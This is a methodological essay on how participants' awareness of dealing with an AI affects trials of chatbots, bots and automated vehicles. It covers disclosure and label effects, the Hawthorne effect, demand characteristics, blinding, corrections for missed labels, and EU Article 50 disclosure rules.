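# Evaluating AI when the people in the trial know they are dealing with an AI

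## What participants know and how it can affect a trial

Researchers test many AI systems by having people interact with them. Drivers share a road with an automated vehicle (AV), which drives itself under at least some conditions. Customers talk to a chatbot, and volunteers bargain with a program or try to make it misbehave. These people often know or come to suspect that they are dealing with an AI, and some of them then act differently. The outcome of the trial therefore depends on what participants believe about the system as well as on the system itself.

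*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which chatbots or human workers made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Without disclosure, the bots sold as well as proficient workers, but telling customers beforehand that the caller was a bot cut purchase rates by more than 79.7 per cent. A company can expect the higher sales figure only if it hides its bots. If it has to disclose them, managers who read only the undisclosed result will badly misjudge what the bots are worth.

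### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is the degree to which the difference a trial finds comes from what the researchers varied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to trials that give only some participants access to an AI, where the question is whether researchers can credibly attribute the difference to the AI rather than to something else that separates the groups. External validity is the degree to which the result holds in the target setting, which is the real use of the system that the trial is supposed to predict.

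A trial can have internal validity without external validity, or the reverse. If some patients get advice from a doctor and others from a program that says it is a program, a comparison of the advice's quality has a problem with internal validity, because the patients may be reacting to the disclosure. If all the patients believe a doctor is writing to them, the comparison is cleaner, but it is less useful to a clinic that plans to tell its patients about the program, because those patients may respond differently.

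Medical researchers often don't describe the target setting at all, according to the *Checklist for the qualitative evaluation of clinical studies*. For a trial of an AI, a useful description would have to include what people in that setting will know about the system.

### AI awareness, study awareness and guesses about the purpose

AI awareness is a participant's belief that the other party, the tool or the author is an AI. Study awareness is a participant's knowledge that someone is observing them or that they are taking part in a study. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find.

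A participant may know that they are dealing with an AI but not that they are in a trial, or the other way round. A customer who answers the phone may recognise a bot within seconds and never learn that anyone is counting purchases for research. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) was nearly the reverse. Participants joined an online discussion on a research platform, where unlabelled AI agents posted in the same format as people and under the same type of display name. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they believed any member of the discussion was an AI.

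In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) ran a small experiment in which 21 writers knew they were in a study and knew they were using an AI, but did not know the study's purpose. They wrote opinion pieces with the help of a chatbot, and Tabach told them the research was about how people use AI writing tools. This was true but incomplete, because the study was testing whether a warning about AI-detection software would change how they wrote. Tabach asked the writers at the end what they thought the study was about, and nobody guessed.

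AI awareness is a belief, so it can be mistaken, and it can range from vague suspicion to certainty. Participants may not believe what researchers tell them. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* (2025), a review of experiments with computer-controlled characters, found that researchers rarely use standard checks of whether participants believed what they were told about who was controlling the character.

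Knowing that a speaker is a machine differs from knowing what its operators want from it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for an assigned stance. Some saw an "AI-generated" label, and others were told that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. Disclosing this intent reduced persuasion. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers recruited 2,800 people to talk about a personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. Banners above the chat, one of which read "This chatbot is AI, not human", changed how people saw the chatbot but didn't weaken its influence on them.

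AI models can often recognise that someone is testing them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) call this ability evaluation awareness in *EvalDetectBench*. It is a separate problem because it concerns how the system behaves, not how the people around it do.

### Study awareness and the Hawthorne effect

When people behave differently because they know they are being studied, this is commonly called the Hawthorne effect. The name comes from research between 1924 and 1933 at Western Electric's telephone factory at Hawthorne, near Chicago, where productivity rose among a selected group of workers whom managers supervised intensively for the research. A methodology textbook introduced the term in 1953, and researchers have used it loosely ever since, often to explain a disappointing result after the fact.

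McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, collected 19 studies designed to detect or measure the Hawthorne effect, all but one of them in the health sciences. Twelve contained at least some statistically significant evidence of it. Across the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the pooled odds ratio was 1.17, meaning the odds of the measured behaviour were about 17 per cent higher when people were being studied. For the five randomised trials among those 14, the odds ratio was only 1.06, and its confidence interval included 1, the value for no effect.

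These averages combine tasks with very different results. In one of the hospital studies, intensive care staff used antiseptic hand rub on 29 per cent of the occasions that called for it while a nurse observed them covertly, and on 45 per cent once they knew about the observation, though the observers had also changed their procedure between the two periods. By contrast, academic peer reviewers who knew they were in a study wrote reviews of about the same quality as those who did not. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect and advised researchers to stop using the term without qualification.

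The hand-rub case is probably the closest to a workplace trial of an AI tool. If doctors know that researchers are counting how often they double-check a diagnostic program's suggestions, they may do so more often than they would on an ordinary day.

A control group does not always reveal that a trial has itself changed people's behaviour. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) describe their own trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both arms while public health data showed a decrease, so the researchers began to wonder whether the trial itself was responsible for the rise. They would have had no reason to suspect this from comparing the two arms alone.

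### Demand characteristics

People who know they are in a study tend to wonder what it is for. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis to participants. These cues include rumours about the research, the wording of the recruitment notice, who the experimenter is and the procedure itself. For example, participants who take the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the experimenter expects a change.

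Orne was struck by how much participants would put up with. Acquaintances who had agreed to do an experimenter a favour tended to ask "Why?" when told it was five push-ups, while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" when given the same request. Other participants worked for hours through a stack of some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each. They tended to carry on even when a card told them, after every sheet, to tear it into at least 32 pieces and start the next. These were informal trials with three or four people in a group. They led Orne to the idea of the "good subject", who wants the study to succeed and, largely without being conscious of it, behaves in a way that supports the hypothesis.

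In a better-controlled experiment on sensory deprivation, Orne's laboratory kept people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so they were not actually deprived of sensation. One group had a red panic button. The other had no button and was told that they were controls. The groups differed in the direction the researchers had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and six of the differences were significant at the lenient 10 per cent level. Similarly, in an AI trial, a long consent form about the dangers of chatbots, followed by a questionnaire about trust, might by itself make people wary.

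Orne suspected that cues influence participants most when they convey an experiment's purpose without making it obvious. Participants who see plainly what the experimenter wants may try so hard to be honest that they push the result the other way. Later evidence fits this reasonably well. Coles, Wyatt and Frank, in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, pooled 252 effects from 52 studies that had openly manipulated such cues. The average shift toward the hypothesis was small, at 0.21 standard deviations, but the predicted range for individual effects ran from 0.89 toward the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. Because the effect varies this much, a researcher cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

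Experimental economists are less worried. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in their field in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and judge that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design normally deals with it. Tabach cites a test with more than 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects.

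Part of the disagreement may come from assuming that correctly guessing a study's hypothesis is enough to change a participant's behaviour. *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)* follows a framework that separates forming a guess about the hypothesis, being motivated to act on it and having a strategy for doing so. Participants who guess that an AI tutor is supposed to help them can give it a high rating more easily than they can get more answers right.

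### Blinding

Medicine deals with the influence of beliefs partly by blinding. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used standard for reporting randomised trials, defines blinding as withholding information about the assigned treatments from people it might influence. It credits the first use to Benjamin Franklin, who blindfolded people so they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular healing technique of the time, and showed that it was a sham.

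A single-blind trial is usually one in which the patients do not know which treatment they are getting. In a double-blind trial, the people treating them do not know either. Placebo effects, which come from expecting a treatment to work, should then be similar in every group. Authors use these terms inconsistently. A survey of researchers behind 200 trials reported as double blind found 18 different combinations of people who had actually been blinded. Under the CONSORT reporting guidelines, authors should state exactly who was blinded.

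The evidence on how much blinding matters is weaker than blinding's reputation suggests. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies that compared results with and without blinding. They found, with low certainty, that trials may slightly overestimate benefits when patients and care providers are not blinded. The evidence is firmer for the people who assess outcomes. In trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, the unblinded ones produced odds ratios about 14 per cent more favourable to the treatment. For AI trials, this is a reason to pay particular attention to whoever scores the system's work.

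Medical blinding conceals which treatment a patient receives, but the patient normally still knows about the trial. Similarly, researchers in a blinded AI trial do not tell participants whether they are dealing with an AI or a human, but participants normally still know they are in a study. Blinding can also fail without the researchers noticing. Orne pointed out that patients on a placebo may work out what they are taking because they lack the side effects that others on the ward have. Participants may likewise recognize an AI because it answers too fast.

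Blinding also has a disadvantage in pragmatic trials, which imitate ordinary practice as closely as possible. CONSORT notes that it makes them less realistic, because patients in real life know what treatment they are getting. A disclosed trial, in which researchers truthfully tell participants that they are dealing with an AI, avoids this problem when future users will also know.

### The roles people play

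What AI awareness changes depends on what the participant is there to do.

Someone who bargains, competes or plays against a system might drive a harder bargain, with less concern for fairness, after learning that it is a program. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* cites research in which people behaved more selfishly toward machines than toward other people. A negotiating program tested only with people who thought it was human may therefore do worse against people who know what it is.

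Bystanders have not chosen to deal with the system and may not know about the trial. A pedestrian who recognises an autonomous vehicle might step into the road sooner, trusting it to brake, or might hang back because there is no driver to make eye contact with.

Users who learn that an adviser is an AI might check its advice more carefully, or stop checking it. This knowledge can also make them more willing to confide in the system. The same review describes an experiment in which socially anxious people revealed more intimate information to a virtual character than to a real person, possibly because they were less afraid of being judged.

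In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. They normally know that the target is an AI, and this shapes their methods. They can paste in strings of nonsense or repeat a request hundreds of times, which would not work on a human clerk. They may also go further than they would with a person whose feelings they could hurt.

Judges rate or compare what the system produces. A judge who learns that an AI wrote a text might mark it down or start looking for telltale phrases. In the second phase of Tabach's experiment, 251 judges made 1,999 choices between pairs of essays, each time picking the one they thought was "written by a human", although both writers had used the same chatbot. They picked the essay by the writer who had been warned about detection software 54.13 per cent of the time, yet Tabach found no measurable difference between the two groups' texts.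 The statistical test treated every choice as independent, but the choices involved only 41 essays, so a few unusual ones could account for the preference.

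## Separating the effect of the AI from the effect of knowing it is one

In the sales calls that Luo, Tong and colleagues studied, bots sold as well as proficient workers unless customers were told beforehand that a bot was calling. If the researchers had compared only the disclosed bots with the human workers, they would have seen a large gap and might have concluded that bots are bad at selling. That comparison changes both who makes the call and what the customer believes about the caller.

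Let Y(s, b) be the average behaviour of participants when the source is s and they believe it is b, where s and b can each be "human" or "AI". The behaviour can be anything a trial measures, such as whether a customer buys. For example, Y(AI, human) is the average behaviour of people who deal with an AI but believe it is human.

The source effect is the change in behaviour caused by replacing a human with an AI while participants' belief stays the same. If they believe throughout that they are dealing with a human, it equals Y(AI, human) − Y(human, human). The label effect is the change caused by telling participants "this is an AI" while the source stays the same. For an AI source, it equals Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human), provided that everyone notices and believes the label.

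A trial that compares a disclosed AI with a known human measures the sum of the two:

Y(AI, AI) − Y(human, human) = [Y(AI, human) − Y(human, human)] + [Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human)]

The first bracket is the source effect and the second is the label effect. Y(AI, human) cancels out when the two are added, so a trial can estimate their sum without measuring that term, but it must measure it to estimate either effect separately.

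The effect of the AI and the effect of knowing it is one can both be sizeable and still nearly cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier study in which AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people gave lower ratings when they believed a reply came from an AI. When both kinds of reply were accurately labelled, the ratings were equivalent, so a study that used only accurate labels would have missed both effects.

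### When source and belief interact

The equation above changes the source first and the belief second. One can also first tell people that a human is an AI, then replace the human with a real AI. The two orders give different answers unless the label has the same effect on both sources.

Suppose a shop measures what percentage of customers accept a proposed settlement of their complaint. The figures are invented.

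| Source | Customers believe it is a human | Customers believe it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 40 |
| AI | 60 | 45 |

The disclosed AI does 5 points worse than the known human. If the shop changes the source first, acceptance goes from 50 to 60 to 45, so the source effect is +10 and the label effect is −15. If it changes the label first, acceptance goes from 50 to 40 to 45, so the label effect is −10 and the source effect is +5. The two estimates of each effect differ by 5 points because the source and the label interact, with the label lowering acceptance by 15 points for the AI and 10 for the human.

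Which figure to use depends on the decision. A shop that already runs an undisclosed AI and expects a disclosure law should use the −15. A shop that employs people and would disclose any AI from the start needs only the total of −5. Someone who wants to measure how good the program is, apart from people's opinions of programs, has to specify whether participants believe they are dealing with a person or an AI. Averaging over both orders gives +7.5 for the source and −12.5 for the label, but neither average exactly fits any practical question.

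Medical researchers have the same problem separating a drug's effect from the effect of expecting it. In an ordinary placebo-controlled trial, they subtract the placebo group's result from the drug group's, which removes the effect of expectations only if it is the same in both groups. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* points out that this subtraction overestimates or underestimates the drug's effect if the drug works differently when people believe they are receiving it. The balanced placebo design tests for this with four groups. Researchers give people either the drug or a placebo, and tell them either that it is the drug or that it is not.

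*A novel provocation protocol to identify nocebo effects in clinical practice* sets out which groups to compare. The drug's own effect is the difference between drug and placebo among people who think they are getting a placebo. The effect of expectation is the difference, among people who actually get a placebo, between those who think it is the drug and those who think it is a placebo. Researchers then report the interaction separately. In the shop example, these comparisons give a source effect of +10, a label effect of −10 and an interaction of −5. Unlike a placebo, a human employee is not inert, so the human row is a convenient baseline rather than a true zero.

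*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* notes that researchers have to deceive people in two of the four groups. For AI, these are the people told that a human is an AI and the people told that an AI is a human. Many studies simplify the design by keeping the source constant and changing only the label. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this is the usual design in research on AI labels, most often with human-made material. Such studies can estimate the effect of the label but not the effect of the source.

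### A repeated game with true and false labels

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues ran all four conditions in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). They recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a single partner. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always earns more in that round by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

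Of the participants, 170 played with a human and knew it, while 180 played with a human the researchers had described as a bot. Another 188 played with a bot and knew it, and 160 played with a bot they had been led to think was human. The bots ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of cases with bots and 41 per cent with humans, whatever they believed about their partner. The bots' advantage grew over the game, mostly because cooperation between humans declined while cooperation with the bots held steady. But disclosing that a partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, enough to make the bot less effective than a human whom participants knew to be human. Players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so the lost cooperation mattered for the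 participants too.

The article plots cooperation round by round in the four conditions but does not give the four averages, though they can be roughly reconstructed from the group sizes and the figures it does give. If disclosure lowered cooperation with the bots by exactly 10 points, participants cooperated with bots about 51 per cent of the time when they thought the partner was human and 41 per cent when they knew it was a bot. If the bot label also lowered cooperation with human partners by 10 points, the rates for humans were about 46 per cent with the true label and 36 per cent with the false one. The source effect would then be +5 points and the label effect −10, so participants would have cooperated 5 points less with a disclosed bot than with a known human.

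The assumption of an equal penalty is a weakness. The regression on all 50 rounds had terms for the source, the label and how each one's influence changed over time, but none for the combination of source and label. It therefore cannot show whether the label hurt bots more than it hurt humans. If the label did hurt bots more, the split would depend on the order.

In the first round, the difference between partners labelled human and partners labelled bot was not statistically significant. It was significant in rounds two and three, even after the researchers controlled for how often the partner had cooperated so far. The penalty may have arisen because participants were less willing to reward a bot's good moves, rather than because they were hostile to it from the start, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

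The partner's behaviour also varied, even when the source was held constant. S++ keeps a running target payoff and becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation as that target falls. The target fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot, because they defected more. Part of the 10 points may therefore come from the bot's response to those extra defections. A company deciding whether to disclose such a bot would want to include that effect, but a psychologist who wants to isolate the prejudice would need a bot that plays a fixed strategy.

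The researchers also tried to remove the penalty without deceiving anyone. They truthfully told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, and added that, according to the data, people do better when they treat the bot like a human. These participants behaved essentially as if they had not read the advice. One sentence before a game is a weak intervention, so this result does not rule out that longer experience or actual evidence would work, although fifty rounds with a cooperative bot did not remove the penalty.

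A smaller weakness is that the researchers assigned participants a human or a bot by sign-up order rather than at random, although it is hard to see why that would matter much. Another concerns the check they ran after the game, when they asked participants to recall what they had heard about their partner. They excluded the ten who could not, along with their partners. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but that doesn't show they believed it.

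*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, reports that studies have repeatedly found lower cooperation with machines. But in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, and whether the partner was labelled human or AI did not.

### Labels that people miss or doubt

A researcher can choose how to label the other party, but the label can only change what participants think they are dealing with if they notice it, understand it and accept it.

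*Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) shows that participants can miss or forget a label saying that an AI wrote a text. The researchers gave 774 German adults a short text about nutrition that ChatGPT had written. For about half of the readers, a note directly below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. The others saw no source. When later asked whether the text had mentioned who wrote it, 58.5 per cent of the 383 readers shown the note said no. Only 135, or 35 per cent, said yes and could also name ChatGPT or an AI.

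Some readers may have noticed the note and then forgotten it, because the question came after they had rated the text and drafted a message to a friend about it. Of the readers who had seen no source, 6.9 per cent wrongly said that there was one.

Labels have worked much better in other studies. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 94.6 per cent of people who saw an AI label believed that an AI was the author, and 89.3 per cent of those who saw a human label believed that a human was. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked British and American respondents to judge a description of campaign contact by either a person or a chatbot. Between 95 and 98 per cent recalled the AI label, but only 61 to 65 per cent recalled the human one. People probably assume a human is involved and pay little attention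 to a label that confirms it. If so, missing a human label does little harm, because those who miss it still assume a human is involved.

Doubt about the label is harder to deal with than inattention, because it can depend on the source. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), some participants who read comments labelled as human suspected an AI because the writing seemed too polished or generic. Some who saw an AI label inferred a human author from typos or emotional language. Suppose that two groups are told they are dealing with a human, and 95 per cent believe it when the source is human but only 70 per cent when it is an AI. The difference between the groups then reflects their beliefs as well as the source.

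Participants sometimes believe false labels about as often as true ones. *Human or machine*, a study of people who edited translations, gave one group a human translation labelled as AI and an AI translation labelled as human. In that group, 90 per cent identified the human translation as machine-produced, and 93 per cent thought the AI translation reflected a human style. In the group given true labels, 87 per cent identified the AI translation as machine-produced, and 93 per cent thought the human translation reflected a human style.

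### Correcting for missed labels

People who miss a label dilute the estimate of its effect. Suppose a shop randomly shows half of its customers a note that its sales assistant is an AI, and 40 per cent of those shown the note take it in. These are the percentages who buy, again with invented figures.

| Customers | Share of customers | Buy without the note | Buy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
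| Would take in the note | 40 | 24 | 14 |
| Would miss the note | 60 | 34 | 34 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 26 |

The note lowers purchases by 10 points among customers who take it in and has no effect on the rest. The shop sees only the bottom row, a drop of 4 points. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of assigning people to a treatment whether or not it reaches them. The shop can recover the effect on customers who took in the note by dividing the observed drop by the share who did, which gives 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points.

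Dropping the customers who missed the note would overstate its effect. In the example, 14 per cent of attentive customers bought, compared with 30 per cent of all customers in the group without the note. That drop of 16 points is too large because attentive customers were already less likely to buy, and nobody can identify the same kind of customer in the group that had no note. EGAP's guide for experimenters, *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, explains that the people a treatment fails to reach are probably not a random subset.

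König and colleagues' data show such a pattern. Readers with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify the AI. Readers who reported seeing a source were less willing to share the information than those who did not (3.34 versus 3.83 on a seven-point scale). The label may have caused this difference, or better-informed people may pass on less nutrition advice.

*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) sets out what the division assumes. The researchers must assign the treatment at random, and one participant's treatment must not affect another participant. The treatment must have no effect, on average, on people who would not take it in. It must also never make anyone less likely to take it in than they would have been in the comparison group. The researchers also need the correct figure for the share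 of participants who took it in.

For AI labels, the shakiest assumption is that the label has no effect on people who don't recall it. A reader might see the note, trust the text a little less and forget the note before being asked about it. The check would count this reader as unaffected, and the correction would then attribute the reader's reaction to people who remembered the note. Asking earlier may itself prompt people to think about who wrote the text. Harden, Sokhey and Runge (2019) suggest timing how long each person keeps the screen open instead of asking. That avoids the prompt, but someone who reads slowly isn't necessarily paying attention.

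An inaccurate check can inflate the corrected figure. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed an experiment in which people read tips for spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions. The original researchers counted people as having taken in the tips only if they got all three right, which 65.6 per cent did. Nakamura and Imai estimated the true share at 83.6 per cent, because people who understand a tip can still answer a question wrongly. Dividing the same difference by 0.656 instead of 0.836 makes the effect look about 27 per cent larger.

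They estimated the figure from how often the answers to the three questions agreed. If mistakes on one question are unrelated to mistakes on the others, both among people who really took in the tips and among those who didn't, the pattern of agreement reveals how accurate each question is and what share of people took in the tips. The method needs at least three questions, so an AI trial with a single yes-or-no question about the label cannot use it. It also fails if something else links the mistakes, such as a confusing word that appears in two of the questions.

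König and colleagues found that the AI label lowered trust by 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from a gain of 0.01 to a loss of 0.28, so the effect was not statistically significant. The simple correction divides these figures by the 35 per cent of readers who could name the AI, which gives a loss of 0.40, with an interval from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.80. The result is still not significant, because the correction increases the estimate and its uncertainty by the same factor. But König and colleagues' conclusion that the label rarely matters even to people who recognise it looks too confident, since their data are also compatible with a substantial loss of trust among those readers.

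Some people in the unlabelled comparison group may already believe that they are dealing with an AI. The usual way to estimate the effect of this belief is to divide the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in the share of people who hold it. If 90 per cent hold it with the label and 30 per cent without, the divisor is 0.6. This assumes that the label has no effect on people who would have held the belief anyway, but being told may still affect them, for instance by turning a suspicion into a certainty.

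Whether to correct the figure depends on the setting where the result will be applied. A publisher that plans to put the same small note under its articles needs the uncorrected figure, provided its readers are about as inattentive as the participants were. The corrected figure is for someone who wants to know what happens when people do know they are dealing with an AI, as they would with a robot or a chatbot that announces itself in every conversation.

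### Why people cannot return to not knowing

Psychologists often prefer to test each person under every condition, because comparing participants with themselves removes most of the variation between people and so allows a smaller sample. Normally half of the participants take the conditions in one order and half in the reverse, which cancels out the effects of practice and fatigue. This doesn't work when the conditions are knowing and not knowing that one is dealing with an AI, because people who have been told can't then be made unaware of it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues note that, as a result, a bot can't ask people for permission to pass as human, since the request would reveal that it is a bot.

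Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, faced this limit with a different kind of knowledge. Their 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to adapt its arguments to it. Participants learned only halfway through that this could happen, so the two unaware conversations always came first. The order of sensing and no sensing varied within each half.

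In the first half of the session, Wei and colleagues found that participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had their data. This comparison was sound because the conversations with and without the data both took place before the disclosure. In the second half, the advantage shrank to 0.33 points and ratings were lower overall. Participants may have been reacting to the disclosure, but they were also further into the session, had already argued with the same chatbot twice and had moved on to other topics.

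Wei and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by modelling a gradual trend across the four conversations together with a sudden step at the midpoint. They found no significant trend in persuasiveness but an estimated drop of 1.57 points at the step. Negative feelings declined gradually and showed no step, which looks more like people getting used to the situation. The sudden drop in persuasiveness fits disclosure better than it fits slow fatigue. But disclosure came at the midpoint for every participant, so anything else that changed then could also have caused the drop. Wei and colleagues accept this and call for a study that discloses the sensing to some participants and not to others.

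The standard solution is to assign different people to know or not know from the start that they are dealing with an AI, and to recruit enough of them to make up for the lost precision. To see how people react to finding out partway through, researchers can disclose at a randomly chosen point or keep a group that learns the truth only at the end of the session. Either way, some people are still unaware at a stage of the session when others already know.

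The limit applies to a particular partner or text, so researchers can still show someone an AI-labelled text and then a different text labelled as human-written. But seeing both labels can change how people respond. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment with Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, in which attributing a profile to an AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. A trial that shows every participant both labels creates that mixture, and may produce a label effect that would not occur in people who only ever meet one kind of source.

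## When awareness is a bias and when it belongs in the test

Researchers who can separate the source effect from the label effect still have to decide what participants in their own trial should know. One argument is that participants should know as much as the system's future users will. It has two premises:

1. A trial should predict what will happen in the target setting.
2. People in the target setting will either know that they are dealing with an AI or not know it.

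If both are true, participants in the trial should know as much about whether they are dealing with an AI as users will. When users will know, researchers should tell participants, because their reactions to dealing with an AI are part of what the trial should measure. When users will not know, the same reactions are a bias.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise that AI awareness changes the behaviour being measured. Callers give the same account number to a bot as to a clerk, so their beliefs may have little effect on a trial of how accurately a bot records account numbers, although some may pronounce the digits more carefully for a machine. Researchers seldom know in advance that awareness makes no difference, so matching is the safer default.

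### Trials that predict no particular setting

Some trials measure what a system or a person can do and aren't meant to predict results in any target setting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) mention a study of whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in spoken conversation. Telling participants which voice is the AI would make that study pointless. Similarly, someone who wants to know how persuasive a program's arguments are, apart from people's opinions of programs, can hide the source even if real users will always know it.

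A capability result is misleading when someone treats it as a forecast, for instance by using the sales that Luo, Tong and colleagues recorded for undisclosed bots to predict sales for bots that a company must disclose.

A blinded trial shows the best result a company could hope for only if awareness always makes results worse. But a counselling program might do better with people who know it is an AI, because some may confide more readily in a machine.

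### When only some users know

The second premise is too simple, because some users will know they are dealing with an AI and others won't. If p is the share of users who are aware, the predicted average behaviour is

p·Y(AI, AI) + (1 − p)·Y(AI, human)

where Y(AI, AI) is the average for users who know and Y(AI, human) the average for users who take the AI for a human.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 per cent of customers know a sales bot is an AI. Of these customers, 2 per cent buy, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't know. The predicted purchase rate across all customers is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 per cent.

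The same reasoning gives the size of the error when awareness in the trial does not match awareness in use. If a share q of participants are aware, the trial's result differs from the real one by

(q − p) × [Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human)]

The term in brackets is the label effect, which is −8 percentage points in this example. A disclosed trial in which everyone believes the label (q = 1) predicts sales of 2 per cent, which is 2.4 points below the real figure of 4.4 per cent. A blinded trial in which everyone takes the bot for a human (q = 0) predicts 10 per cent, which is 5.6 points too high. The disclosed trial is closer because more than half of real customers know they are dealing with a bot.

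The company may not know p precisely. If p could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, predicted sales range from 6 per cent down to 2.8 per cent. The company could ask a sample of customers after their calls whether they thought they had spoken to a person, although the question might make some of them suspicious. It should not assume that a notice makes p equal to 1. If only 35 per cent of customers took in the notice, like the readers König and colleagues studied, the sales bot would sell to 7.2 per cent of customers.

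Awareness also changes over time. A new disclosure law can raise it within weeks. But the European Commission warns that people may overlook notices they see all the time, which it calls "banner blindness". It also says that it is becoming harder to tell whether one is dealing with an AI. A trial's forecast can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the system.

The weighted prediction can also be wrong because it assumes that people who realise they are dealing with an AI would otherwise behave like those who don't. Suppose instead that the 70 per cent of customers who would spot the bot are harder to sell to. If they took it for a human, 7 per cent of them would buy, compared with 17 per cent of the less observant customers. In both groups, 2 per cent would buy if they knew it was a bot. In a trial that randomly told customers the truth or kept it from them, the average purchase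 rates would still be 2 per cent for those told and 10 per cent for the rest, giving a weighted prediction of 4.4 per cent. In real use, the observant customers would buy at 2 per cent and the others at 17 per cent, so the overall rate would be 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 17 = 6.5 per cent.

Researchers can avoid this error by copying the conditions of use, including the exact notice and any clues in the bot's voice or timing, and letting participants notice these or not. They then don't need to know p, provided the participants resemble real customers. But the result holds only for that notice, so a company still choosing between notices would have to test each one or use the weighted prediction as an approximation.

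Both methods can miss changes in awareness within a single conversation. Some customers will begin unaware that they are dealing with an AI, grow suspicious and find out near the end. They may react more strongly than people who knew from the start, because they feel tricked.

### Study awareness remains

Participants who are told they are dealing with an AI may know exactly what future users will know about the system, but still behave differently because they know researchers are watching.

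A trial can measure the effect of a label accurately and still forecast sales poorly. Suppose that knowing they are in a study makes all participants slightly more willing to buy, adding 3 points to sales both among those who know they are dealing with an AI and among those who don't. The rates become 5 and 13 per cent. The label effect is still −8 points, because the added points cancel out when researchers subtract one rate from the other. But the sales forecast rises from 4.4 to 7.4 per cent.

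The addition may also differ between the groups. Participants told they are talking to a new AI may guess that the study is about the AI and politely give it a chance, which would make the label look less harmful than it is.

Knowing that they are in a study can also affect whether people suspect they are dealing with an AI. Someone who joins an online chat for a research payment has more reason to wonder whether the other party is human than someone who contacts their bank. Participants in a blinded trial may therefore be more suspicious than ordinary users. Asking them afterwards what they believed helps to detect this, but the only way to remove the cause is to study people who do not know about the research.

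### What disclosure laws require

Whether users will know they are dealing with an AI is partly a legal question. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50(1) covers AI systems that interact directly with people. It requires providers (roughly, the organisations that put a system on the market or into service under their own name) to design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest. According to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

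The European Commission has adopted *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which take a strict view of what counts as disclosure under these duties. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the bot an "assistant". One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually do, but riskier uses, such as companion chatbots, are likely to need periodic reminders. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

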